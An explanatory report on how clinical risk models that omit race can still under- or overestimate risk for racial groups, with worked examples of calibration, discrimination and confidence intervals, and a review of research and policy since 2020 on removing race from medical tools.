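# Why a clinical risk model that omits race can still be miscalibrated across racial groups, and whether the differences should be corrected

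## What is a calibrated risk estimate, and why was race removed from clinical models?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that they have or will develop a condition. Doctors use such models to help decide who gets a scan, a drug or an operation. For decades, many American models included race as an input. Since 2020, medical societies and hospitals have removed it from several widely used models, mostly because critics argued that race was a poor substitute for biology and that adjusting for it could steer care away from people who needed it. A model without race can still underestimate risk for one racial group and overestimate it for another.

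### One patient and one threshold

A doctor is deciding whether to offer a 58-year-old woman a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The doctor enters her age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking habits and whether she has diabetes into a risk model. The model multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results into a score, *s*. It converts the score into a probability of heart attack or stroke, commonly with the logistic formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*), which keeps the answer between 0 and 1. To find the weights, a computer searches for the set that best fits the records of which earlier patients went on to have a heart attack or stroke.

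This woman's score is −2.59, which the formula converts to a 7% risk over the next ten years. Suppose her clinic recommends statins above a risk of 7.5%, called the decision threshold. Her risk is just below it, so she does not get a prescription.

A race-aware model would have one more term in the sum, a weight that applies if her record lists a particular race. A race-blind model has no such term. (Researchers also write "race-free", "race-neutral" or "race-unaware" for the same thing.)

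Nobody can tell from her case alone whether 7% was right, because either outcome, a heart attack or none, is compatible with that estimate. Checking a probability requires outcomes from many patients.

### Checking the number against what happened

The observed event rate is the share of a group whose records show the outcome. If 80 of 1,000 patients have a recorded heart attack or stroke within ten years, the rate is 8%. The observed rate can differ from the share who actually had one, since some events go unrecorded.

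Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed event rate. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* that when a well-calibrated model predicts a 30% risk, the event should occur about 30% of the time. A cruder check is the E/O ratio, which divides the expected number of events (the sum of everyone's predicted probabilities) by the number observed. If 80 events are expected and 100 occur, the ratio is 0.8 and the model underestimates risk. A ratio above 1 means it overestimates risk. The ratio can be exactly 1 even when the model overstates low risks and understates high ones, because the two errors can cancel out in the total.

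Errors can cancel between groups of people too. Here is an invented clinic of 1,000 patients, in which the model predicts an average risk of 8% for each of two equally large groups:

| | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | E/O ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Group B | 500 | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows no overall error, but the model predicts a fifth fewer events than occurred in group A and a third more than occurred in group B. Calibration within groups is the stricter requirement that predictions match observed rates inside each group, at every level of predicted risk. For example, in each group, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the event.

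If the 58-year-old is in group A, and the model underestimates that group's risk by the same proportion at every level, then the event rate among group A patients with readings like hers is 7% divided by 0.80, or 8.75%, which is over the clinic's threshold. Among group B patients with the same readings, it is 5.25%. Half the patients with her readings are in each group, so the overall rate is 7%, and the model's estimate is correct for them as a whole but too low for those in group A. Whether she gets the drug therefore depends on whether the clinic uses the rate for group A or the rate for both groups combined.

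Chakradeo and colleagues cite a real model that shows the same pattern. The Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which predicts type 2 diabetes, systematically overestimated risk in non-Hispanic White patients and underestimated it in non-Hispanic Black patients.

### Ranking patients is a different skill

A model can also be good or bad at discrimination, which in statistics means ranking patients correctly by risk and has nothing to do with prejudice. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.75 means the model ranks such pairs correctly three times in four, while random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

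Good discrimination does not imply good calibration. Suppose a model assigns three patients accurate risks of 4%, 10% and 20%. Halving every prediction, to 2%, 5% and 10%, preserves their order and therefore the AUC, but the model now predicts half as many events as will occur. Conversely, a model that gave all 1,000 patients in the invented clinic a risk of 8% would have a perfect overall E/O ratio but could not rank them by risk.

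This matters for race because a model can underestimate risk by the same amount for everyone in one group without changing how it ranks those patients. A developer could therefore find equal AUCs for groups A and B even though the model underestimates risk throughout group A.

Demographic parity is another requirement, and it doesn't compare predictions with outcomes. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, define it as flagging the same proportion of a protected group as of the whole population. If the model puts 20% of all patients above the threshold, it should put 20% of group A above it. A looser version requires only equal average predictions. The invented clinic's model meets that version because its predictions average 8% in each group, but it is miscalibrated. Raising the average to 10% in group A and lowering it to 6% in group B would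 make the predicted and observed totals match in each group, but would break parity.

### What the race column holds

Race in a medical record is a social category, usually reported by the patient. *Race, ethnicity, and considerations for data collection and analysis in research studies* describes risk calculators that adjust for presumed biological differences between these self-reported groups. Such adjustments treat a social category as a biological one. According to *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the American health-policy research organisation KFF, some diseases are more common in people of certain genetic ancestry, but ancestry correlates poorly with commonly used racial categories.

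Race can still predict illness. Suppose that living beside a busy road raises the risk of heart disease, that the model has no input for air quality, and that one group lives beside busy roads more often than another. A regression that includes race will then give it some weight, because race partly indicates who lives beside a busy road. Statisticians call such a variable a proxy. Moving a patient to a street with cleaner air might lower her risk of a heart attack, but changing the race entered in her record would change the prediction without changing her actual risk.

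A variable can improve a prediction without causing the outcome. Much of the argument over race in medicine is about whether better prediction is a good enough reason to use it. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) describes race as an imprecise stand-in both for genetic variation, which is continuous, and for a lifetime of environmental exposures. The paper traces the practice of correcting for race to the nineteenth century and the spirometer, a device for measuring lung capacity.

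### The critique of 2020

In 2003 the *New England Journal of Medicine* hosted a debate on race in medicine, and the accompanying commentary called it unwise to stop recording race. In June 2020 the same journal published a much more critical paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, in which Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) compiled a partial list of thirteen race-adjusted tools, from cardiology to urology, and asked what justified the adjustments.

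Adjusting for race lowered Black patients' estimated risk in some models and raised it in others. An American Heart Association score for the risk of dying in hospital with heart failure added three points for any patient who was not Black, which gave Black patients a lower estimated risk. In a Society of Thoracic Surgeons calculator, changing the entry from White to Black for a low-risk patient having a coronary bypass raised the estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%. The American version of FRAX, which estimates the risk of a bone fracture, multiplied a woman's risk by 0.43 if she was Black, 0.50 if Asian and 0.53 if Hispanic.

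Vyas and colleagues thought all of these adjustments could cause harm. A low score for heart failure might keep a Black patient from specialist care, and a high score for surgical risk might keep another from a useful operation. A higher score leads to more care in some settings and less in others, so knowing whether an adjustment raises or lowers the score is not enough to tell whom it hurts.

The critics conceded that the developers had followed "a defensible empirical logic" when they looked for patient characteristics that correlated with the outcome, found that race was often one of them, and included it. But in the critics' view, the developers hadn't explained why race correlated with the outcome. A genetic cause might justify an adjustment, but the critics thought one exceedingly unlikely in most cases, since studies keep finding more genetic variation within racial groups than between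 them. They thought the differences more probably reflected the effects of racism, including chronic stress and its physical consequences. An adjustment does nothing about such a cause, and if it also discourages doctors from offering treatment, it makes the tool add to the disadvantage.

They also had the practical complaint that American researchers typically sorted patients into five races and two ethnicities, but had no guidelines for classifying a patient who was both Black and Hispanic, or who had one White parent and one Black parent. They found the choice of variables selective, too. A calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean included race and ethnicity but omitted marital status and insurance type, although the study behind it had linked all of these to the outcome.

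The paper's case is strong on the origins of the adjustments but weaker on harm. Several developers had offered no explanation for the racial difference they were encoding. For the STONE score, which estimates the chance of a kidney stone, a later validation study found that race did not predict stones at all, so even the statistical case for that adjustment failed. Most of the paper's examples of harm describe what a tool could do to patients. The heart-failure passage cites a Boston study in which Black and Latinx patients were less likely than White patients to be admitted to the cardiology ward, but it does not show that the score contributed to this difference.

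"Hidden in Plain Sight" states that "we do not believe that physicians should ignore race." It supports keeping race in descriptive statistics, where it exposes inequities, but accepts race correction in tools that direct care only if the correction rests on robust evidence, has a plausible causal mechanism, and would relieve inequities rather than worsen them. None of these conditions directly addresses how accurate the model will be for each group after the correction is removed.

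### What changed afterwards

The paper appeared within weeks of the murder of George Floyd and in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which hit minority communities hard. Horsfall and colleagues credit those two events with bringing unprecedented scrutiny to clinical algorithms that used race. Revisions followed quickly in obstetrics and kidney medicine, where they judge the biological case for adjustment to have been especially weak. The best-known changes are these:

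| Tool | What it did with race | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function estimated from blood creatinine | Raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients | New equation without race, 2021 |
| Chance of vaginal birth after caesarean | Lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women | New calculator without race, 2021 |
| Lung function tests | Applied correction factors of 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients | European and American lung societies endorsed race-neutral equations, 2023 |
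| Ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease | Gave Black patients a higher risk than others with equivalent risk factors | American Heart Association's PREVENT equations without race, 2023 |

The kidney equations estimate how well the kidneys work, and the lung equations estimate how well the lungs should work, so they are not strictly risk models. They are part of the same history because doctors use them as they use risk models, by comparing a number with a threshold.

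By late 2026, the move away from race-based clinical tools was under way but incomplete. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from them. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race adjustments from four algorithms. But McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, noted in October that health systems had adopted the new kidney equation unevenly in the five years since its release. In June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free kidney estimates in decisions about medication. CHCF, a California health foundation, says race-based tools survive because clinicians, software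 vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the system, and nobody in particular has the job of retiring them.

People disagree about whether removing race makes clinical models more accurate. An Undark opinion essay, *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), argues that "once race was removed from the equation, the science got more accurate." *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports a concern among people who build and use risk models that omitting race could make predictions worse for everyone and particularly disadvantage minority patients. According to Horsfall and colleagues, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed the evidence in 2024 and concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical setting.

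Overall performance figures cannot show whether a model is calibrated within each racial group, as the invented clinic's perfect overall E/O ratio illustrated. *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the revised birth calculator has excellent calibration and an AUC similar to its predecessor's, but these are overall figures. Vyas and colleagues pointed to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, which returns higher scores for Black defendants even though it does not take race as an input. Those higher scores are not necessarily wrong. Checking whether they are, or whether removing race from a clinical model also removes the difference in accuracy between groups, requires comparing predictions with outcomes in each group.

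## How can a model that never sees race misjudge the risk of a racial group?

A race-blind model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same inputs. If two groups have different event rates at those inputs, no single prediction can be right for both. The best-fitting prediction is an average of the two rates, so it is too high for one group and too low for the other.

### Where the average comes from

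Suppose 700 patients have identical entries in a risk model, and 38 of them go on to have a heart attack or stroke. The model has to give all 700 the same probability. Fitting a model means choosing the predictions closest to the outcomes, which are coded as 1 for an event and 0 for no event. The average squared distance is smallest when the prediction is 38/700, or 5.43%. Logistic regression uses a logarithmic penalty instead, but the best prediction is the same. For any set of inputs, then, the best race-blind prediction is the event rate among everyone with those inputs.

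Now split the 700 patients by race. Write *x* for the inputs, *r_g*(*x*) for the event rate among members of group *g* with those inputs, and *P*(*g*|*x*) for group *g*'s share of the patients with those inputs. Adding up the groups' events gives the best blind prediction:

*r*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*g*|*x*) × *r_g*(*x*), summed over all groups *g*

The error for group *g* is *r*(*x*) − *r_g*(*x*). With only two groups, A and B, it simplifies to:

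Error for A = *P*(B|*x*) × [*r_B*(*x*) − *r_A*(*x*)]

Error for B = *P*(A|*x*) × [*r_A*(*x*) − *r_B*(*x*)]

Each group's error is the gap between the two groups' risks multiplied by the other group's share of the patients. The model always underestimates the risk of the group with the higher risk at those inputs, and a group's error grows as its share shrinks.

The errors vanish in two situations. One is that the groups have the same risk at the same inputs, so race adds no information once the inputs are known. The other is that the inputs reveal race completely, so that everyone with a given set of inputs belongs to one group. A model with such inputs is race-aware in all but name. Most real inputs reveal race only in part, though even clinical notes with race redacted can differ detectably between groups, as *Write It Like You See It* (2022) found. (With three or more groups, a group whose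 risk happens to equal the average also escapes error.)

More data will not remove the problem. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) split the extra error of a blind model, compared with the best possible race-aware one, into three parts. The first comes from a limited number of records and the second from too simple a formula. Both can shrink towards zero with more records and a more flexible model. The third is the variation in risk between groups at the same inputs, which would remain however many more records a hospital collected with the same columns.

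The miscalibration can also be small. Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and found that leaving out the group variable made the predictions only slightly less calibrated. The groups' margins of error still overlapped at every level of the score, although this is a lenient test. But the group variable evidently added little to the other inputs, which included education and working hours.

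### A worked example

In an invented example, a model predicts risk for 1,000 patients using only whether each has high blood pressure. Group A has 800 patients, of whom 25% have high blood pressure. Group B has 200, of whom 50% do. High blood pressure doubles the risk in both groups, but patients in group B have a higher risk than those in group A, with or without it.

| | Patients | Events | Observed risk | Blind prediction | Error (percentage points) |
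|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, normal blood pressure | 600 | 30 | 5% | 5.43% | +0.43 |
| A, high blood pressure | 200 | 20 | 10% | 12% | +2.00 |
| B, normal blood pressure | 100 | 8 | 8% | 5.43% | −2.57 |
| B, high blood pressure | 100 | 16 | 16% | 12% | −4.00 |

The 5.43% is the rate among the 700 patients with normal blood pressure, and the 12% is the rate among the 300 with high blood pressure (36 events). Across all patients, the model predicts 74 events and 74 occur, an average risk of 7.4%. But it predicts an average risk of 7.1% for group A, where the observed rate is 6.25% (an E/O ratio of 1.13), and 8.7% for group B, where the observed rate is 12% (a ratio of 0.73).

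In effect, the model shifts 6.57 predicted events from group B to group A. A measure of miscalibration in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives the same figure, 0.00657, or 6.57 events per 1,000 patients. It takes the gap between the groups' event rates at each score and gives most weight to scores that many patients share and at which the groups are evenly mixed. When nearly everyone with a score belongs to one group, a gap adds little to the measure, even though the score is off by almost the full gap for the few patients from the other group.

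The blind model underestimates group B's risk by 27%, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice. The model's average squared error is 0.0676, and adding race lowers it by less than half a percent, to 0.0673. Liu and colleagues proved that a low overall error limits how miscalibrated a model can be within a group, but the limit is looser for smaller groups. In this example, their formula allows an average error of up to 4 percentage points for group A and 8 for group B. The actual averages are 0.8 and 3.3 points.

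### The gap that the blind model does predict

A model that omits race, such as COMPAS, can still give one racial group a higher average risk than another. In the example, the blind model's average risk is 1.6 percentage points higher for group B than for group A because high blood pressure is more common in group B. The observed gap is 5.75 points. The model captures only the part of the gap associated with blood pressure and misses the difference between the groups among people with the same blood pressure.

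The race-blind model also overestimates the effect of high blood pressure. High blood pressure doubles the risk within each group, but the model's prediction rises 2.2-fold, from 5.43% to 12%. Patients with high blood pressure are more likely than other patients to belong to group B, so blood pressure acts partly as a proxy for whatever else raises that group's risk. The model therefore overestimates risk by 2 percentage points for group A patients with high blood pressure.

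The predicted gap can also be too large. Suppose group B's risks were 4% and 8%, lower than group A's at the same blood pressure. The observed rates would then be nearly equal, at 6% for B and 6.25% for A. The blind model would still predict a higher average risk for B, 7.1% against 6.0%, because of B's higher blood pressure, and so would overestimate B's risk.

Models differ in how much of the risk gap between racial groups their other inputs can capture. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a three-year event rate of 35.9% in Black patients and 20.7% in White patients, but estimates that removing race from its model would lower the prediction for a Black patient at average risk by only about 3 percentage points. The other inputs accounted for most of the 15-point difference. Refitting the model without race, instead of just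 deleting the race term, would probably reduce the error further, because the weights on the other inputs could change to capture part of the effect.

### Causes missing from the model

Two groups with the same blood pressure can have different risks. One explanation is that a cause the model omits, such as living beside a busy road, is more common in one group.

Exposure to busy roads could explain the entire difference in risk between the groups in the example. Suppose that people with normal blood pressure have a 12% risk if they live beside a busy road and a 4% risk if they don't, whatever their race, and that high blood pressure doubles both figures. Suppose also that one in eight people in group A and half of group B live beside such a road. Group A's risks would then be 5% with normal blood pressure and 10% with high blood pressure, and group B's would be 8% and 16%, as in the table.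 If the developer added whether each person lives beside a busy road to the blind model, it would be calibrated in both groups, and adding race as well would not improve its predictions.

Without that column, adding race would calibrate the model within each group, but the model would still average over street types. It would predict 8% for everyone in group B with normal blood pressure, although the rate for those on quiet streets is 4%, which is closer to the blind model's 5.43%. Adding race moves the prediction closer to the rate for people with the same blood pressure and street type for 800 of the 1,000 patients, and further from it for 200. Those 200 are the 100 people in group A who live beside busy roads and the 100 in group B who don't. A model can therefore be calibrated within racial groups and still make systematic errors for people who are unlike most of their group.

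The same pattern appears in real data on diabetes. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used a national American survey of about 18,000 adults to build a blind model based only on age and body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among White patients with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% had it.

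*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses the same survey to describe two hypothetical patients. The blind model predicts a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, but the observed rate among Asian patients with that prediction is close to 2%. It predicts 1.9% for a 40-year-old White patient with a body mass index of 20.5, but the observed rate among White patients with that prediction is 1.3%. The model therefore wrongly ranks the White patient as the riskier of the two.

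Coots and colleagues then tried to correct the miscalibration without using race. They added about ten more inputs, including waist circumference, diabetes in close relatives, income, health insurance and whether the patient had enough to eat, but the miscalibration persisted. This suggests that the remaining causes are either missing from the longer list or measured too crudely by it. For example, a person's income in the year of a survey may be a poor measure of the diet she grew up with. The result doesn't show whether these causes are social, environmental or genetic.

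Prediction doesn't require an answer to that. *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (Manski, 2021) compares race with a family history of breast cancer, which predicts the disease because relatives share both genes and surroundings. A model can use family history even if no one knows how much each contributes. Vyas and colleagues demand a plausible causal mechanism, but Manski argues that risk assessment needs only a statistical association. He also expects that direct knowledge of patients' DNA and surroundings might make race irrelevant, as the column for roads does in the example.

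The association does have to hold where doctors use the model. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues make this a condition of valid prediction in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, the recommendations of a 14-member expert panel. Race can stop working as a proxy when circumstances change. In a city where both groups live beside busy roads equally often, the race-aware model from the example would wrongly predict a difference. So explaining an association is useful even to someone who cares only about prediction, because it helps them tell where the association will hold.

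*Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, a study of eligibility for lung cancer screening, found that removing race and ethnicity miscalibrated its models. It suggests that race can represent environmental and social risks that are hard to determine in a clinic.

### The larger group's weight in the fit

In the worked example, the blind model overestimates group A's risk by 13% and underestimates group B's by 27%. Both errors come from the same 6.57 misplaced events, but the percentages differ because group A had 50 events and group B only 24. If each group had 500 patients and the same risks, the blind predictions would rise to 6.2% and 14%. The model would then overestimate group A's risk by 30% and underestimate group B's by 16%. A group's size affects how large its error is, and the direction of the error depends on which group has the higher risk at the same inputs.

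In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) argue that leaving out race will often disadvantage minority groups in particular, because the predictions more closely reflect "outcomes and associations for patients in the majority". This means the majority in the records used to fit the model, which may not be the majority in the clinic. The Framingham Heart Study, which became the basis of influential heart-risk scores, is an extreme case because it drew its participants from a racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts. If the example's model were fitted to group A alone, it would predict risks of 5% and 10%. Its average prediction for group B would be 7.5%, against an observed 12%, an E/O ratio of 0.63.

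Paulus and Kent's word "associations" refers to a further problem: an input can be related to risk differently in different groups. A real model has too many combinations of inputs to calculate an event rate for each, so it gives each input one weight and applies it to everybody. Suppose smoking raised the risk threefold in one group and twofold in the other. A single weight for smoking would be wrong for at least one group, and would usually be closer to the larger group's value. The model could then err in opposite directions for smokers and non-smokers in the same group, and an average for the whole group would hide these errors.

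Limited data can make the problem worse. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses the case where a developer uses a sample to estimate one set of weights for two groups. Because the groups have different mixes of inputs, the same chance error in a weight can reduce accuracy more for one group than for the other. It can even reduce the error for one group while increasing it by a larger amount for the other. A small overall loss of accuracy can therefore hide a larger change in how errors are divided between the groups.

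### Inputs that are less reliable for one group

An input can also mean different things in different groups. Paulus and Kent call this feature bias. Their example is a previous hospital stay, which indicates less about a patient's health if the threshold for admitting people differs between groups.

Measurement error can make a model misjudge a group's risk even when it affects every group equally. Suppose blood pressure averages 120 in group A and 130 in group B, and a faulty cuff adds random error to everyone's reading. A reading of 140 is more likely to be an overestimate in group A, where true pressures that high are rarer. Among patients with the same reading, those in group B therefore have a higher true pressure on average. Even if pressure alone determined risk, race would still help predict it. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows this mathematically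 for linear models with unlimited data. The noisier the inputs, the more weight the best-fitting model gives to group membership, and including group membership reduces the difference in error between the groups.

The reliability of medical records also often differs between groups. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two American health systems. At the University of Utah, 42.8% of White patients and 17.3% of Black patients had a family history of cancer on file. At NYU Langone in New York, the figures were 33.8% and 24.4%. A real difference in relatives' cancers could account for some of this, but Black patients were also less likely to have a family history of any disease on file, by about 17 percentage points in Utah and 5 in New York. Gaps in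 these records are the norm for everyone. Harris, Bather and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation*, used data from the same two systems and had to exclude 61% of the Utah patients and 73% of the New York patients because they had no family cancer history on record.

A model that treats a blank family history as "no affected relatives" will underestimate risk wherever blanks are common. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested whether this affects predictions of colorectal cancer. They used the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mainly through community health centres in twelve southeastern states. Their sample had 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 with no previous colorectal cancer, of whom 69% were Black and 31% White.

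Black participants were less likely than White participants to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although their ten-year rate of colorectal cancer was slightly higher (1.5% against 1.3%). The researchers then used the odds ratio to measure how well a reported family history predicted the disease. This ratio divides the odds of cancer among people with a reported history by the odds among everyone else, and for a disease this rare it is close to a ratio of risks. After adjustment for age, it was 1.74 for White participants and 0.98 for Black participants, so a reported family history predicted cancer only among White participants.

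Zink and colleagues fitted a race-blind and a race-aware model using the inputs of a standard National Institutes of Health risk tool, such as age, sex, screening history and smoking. The race-blind model applied a single odds ratio for family history, 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. The race-aware model allowed each group its own odds ratio and baseline risk. The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants, even though they were the larger group, and overestimated it for White participants. The race-aware model was better calibrated for both.

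The choice of model also changed who counted as high-risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the top half of predicted risk under the blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware one. The blind figure is below their 69% share of the sample, despite their higher cancer rate. White participants were older on average, and the blind model accounted for age but not for the other reasons why risk differed. The AUC was similar for both models, at 0.606 for the blind model and 0.613 for the race-aware one.

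The researchers checked several other explanations. They added education, household income and health insurance to see whether omitted causes were responsible. They tested the coding of family history by treating "don't know" as its own category, then by grouping it with "yes" instead of "no". They also tried other definitions of the cancer outcome, in case missed diagnoses were distorting the comparison. Family history remained more predictive for White participants in every analysis. The researchers concluded that under-reporting was an important contributor, but that other effects might also play a part.

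There is strong evidence that family history predicts risk differently in the two groups, but weaker evidence that missing reports are the reason. As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of a group has an affected relative, that this multiplies their risk by 1.74, and that half of them don't report it. Those who do report it still have 1.74 times the baseline risk. Among everyone else, about one in twenty has an unreported affected relative, which raises the average risk by only 4%. The ratio therefore falls from 1.74 to about 1.67, still far above the 0.98 found for Black participants. Unless the unreported cases carried unusually high risk, something else must have contributed, such as people mistakenly reporting colorectal cancer in a relative, or a real difference in how family history relates to risk. Chance may also have widened the gap, since the margins of error run from 1.25 to 2.38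 for White participants and from 0.72 to 1.29 for Black participants.

Family history also cannot explain most of the change in who counted as high-risk, because only 6.7% of participants reported one. Among the rest, the race-aware model gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of White participants with otherwise identical inputs. This higher baseline must account for most of the shift from 66.1% to 74.4%. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher baseline to several factors besides knowledge of family history, including unequal screening, access to care and environment.

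## How is miscalibration in a group measured, and when is it only chance?

To check whether a model is miscalibrated in a racial group, researchers apply it unchanged to patients whose data were not used to build it, then compare its predictions with outcomes within each group. In a small group, chance alone can produce a large apparent error.

### Choosing the outcome and the time horizon

Checking a ten-year risk takes ten years of records, but many patients leave the records earlier because they move or change insurer. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate as one way to find the observed risk despite these gaps. For each year, the method takes the share of patients still under observation who have no event, then multiplies the yearly shares to estimate the chance of going ten years without one. If 2% of the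 remaining patients have an event each year, the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. This assumes that patients who left had events at the same rate as those who stayed.

That assumption fails for patients who died of something else. They can no longer have a heart attack, but the method treats them as if they could, so it overstates the observed risk. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, therefore tell researchers to account for such competing events. The mistake can affect racial groups unequally. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, examined the Pooled Cohort Equations, an American heart-risk model that ignores competing deaths. Black Americans have higher death rates at a given age, so the equations may overestimate risk more for them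 than for White Americans. If the validation study also ignores competing deaths, predicted and observed risk are both too high, and the model can look calibrated.

Treatment can also lower a group's observed event rate, which makes a sound model seem to overestimate risk.

### The E/O ratio and the calibration curve

The natural first calculation is the E/O ratio for each group. In this invented group the ratio is 1, although the model is wrong for both halves:

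| | Patients | Predicted risk | Expected events | Observed events | E/O ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 500 | 2% | 10 | 25 | 0.40 |
| Higher-risk half | 500 | 18% | 90 | 75 | 1.20 |
| Whole group | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

If doctors offered treatment above a risk of 4%, everyone in the lower-risk half would miss out, although their actual risk is 5%.

A calibration curve shows miscalibration by plotting the observed event rate against the predicted risk. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Many researchers sort patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot one point for each group. Riley and colleagues instead recommend fitting a smooth curve to the individual patients, because ten points can miss the worst errors. They tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 38,642 patients. Nine of the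 ten points fell below a predicted risk of 20%, and the tenth averaged about 40%. The points therefore did not show how well the model was calibrated for patients with higher predictions, where it overestimated risk most.

A model can have a perfect calibration curve for the whole population and still be miscalibrated by race. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describe four levels of calibration. The strictest requires predictions to match observed rates for every combination of the model's inputs, which they consider practically unachievable. The best possible race-blind model would meet that standard but could still be miscalibrated for each racial group, so researchers have to draw a separate curve for each.

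### Intercepts and slopes

Two numbers commonly summarise the curve. Both use log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which turn a probability back into the score *s* from the logistic formula. Researchers fit this equation to the new patients:

log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × predicted log odds

The calibration slope is *b*. If it is below 1, the predictions are too spread out, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If it is above 1, they are too close together. To get the calibration intercept, researchers fix *b* at 1 and estimate only *a*. A positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk on average. In the invented group, the intercept is 0 because the predicted and observed totals match, and the slope is 0.51 because the predictions are too extreme at both ends.

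Both numbers are needed because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The heart-attack model had an E/O ratio of 0.99 but a slope of 0.72. Riley and colleagues also tested a model of breast cancer recurrence that had a slope of 1.10, statistically indistinguishable from 1, but an E/O ratio of 0.79. Stevens and Poppe, in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, reviewed 33 validation papers from 2017 and 2018 and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

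Calibration slopes from different studies may not be comparable, because researchers calculate them differently. Suppose a model predicts risks of 2% and 10% for two sets of patients whose actual rates are 4% and 20%. The slope on the log-odds scale is 1.06, close to the ideal of 1, even though the model predicts only half the events. The slope of actual rates against predicted risks is 2. *Comparing predictions among competing risks models with rare events* defines the slope in another way, using a linear regression on the log odds of having had the event by a fixed time.

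The choice can change the slope substantially. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* reports several slopes for one model in the same 140 patients. The slope on the model's score was 0.46, while slopes from grouped plots were 0.50 at 12 months, 0.75 at 24 months and 0.44 at 36 months. If one study reported 0.46 for Black patients and another reported 0.75 for White patients, the difference could come from how the slopes were calculated, so it would not show that the model worked better for White patients.

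### How large an error chance can produce

A group's E/O ratio would vary from sample to sample even if the model were perfect. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* gives an approximate standard error for the logarithm of the ratio, treating the expected number as fixed:

standard error of ln(O/E) = √[(1 − *p*)/(*n* × *p*)]

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p* the observed event rate, so *n* × *p* is the number of events. When events are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1 and the standard error is about one over the square root of the number of events. It is the same for E/O, because inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm. The 95% confidence interval then runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96/√events) to the estimate multiplied by it:

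| Events in the group | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.68 to 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 400 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

A study's ability to detect miscalibration in a group depends much more on the number of events than on the number of patients. To distinguish an E/O ratio of 0.90 from 1, a study needs about 350 events in the group. If 8% of patients have the event, that takes more than 4,300 patients. Even then, the study would miss a true ratio of 0.90 about half the time.

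In the invented clinic of 1,000 patients from the start of this report, group A had 50 events and a ratio of 0.80 (interval 0.61 to 1.06), and group B had 30 events and a ratio of 1.33 (interval 0.93 to 1.91). With so few events, chance could explain either group's error. But B's ratio is 1.67 times A's, and the interval for that comparison runs from 1.06 to 2.62. This suggests that calibration differs between the groups, although the data don't establish that the model is miscalibrated for either group considered alone. Researchers who want to know whether calibration differs by race should calculate an interval for the comparison between groups.

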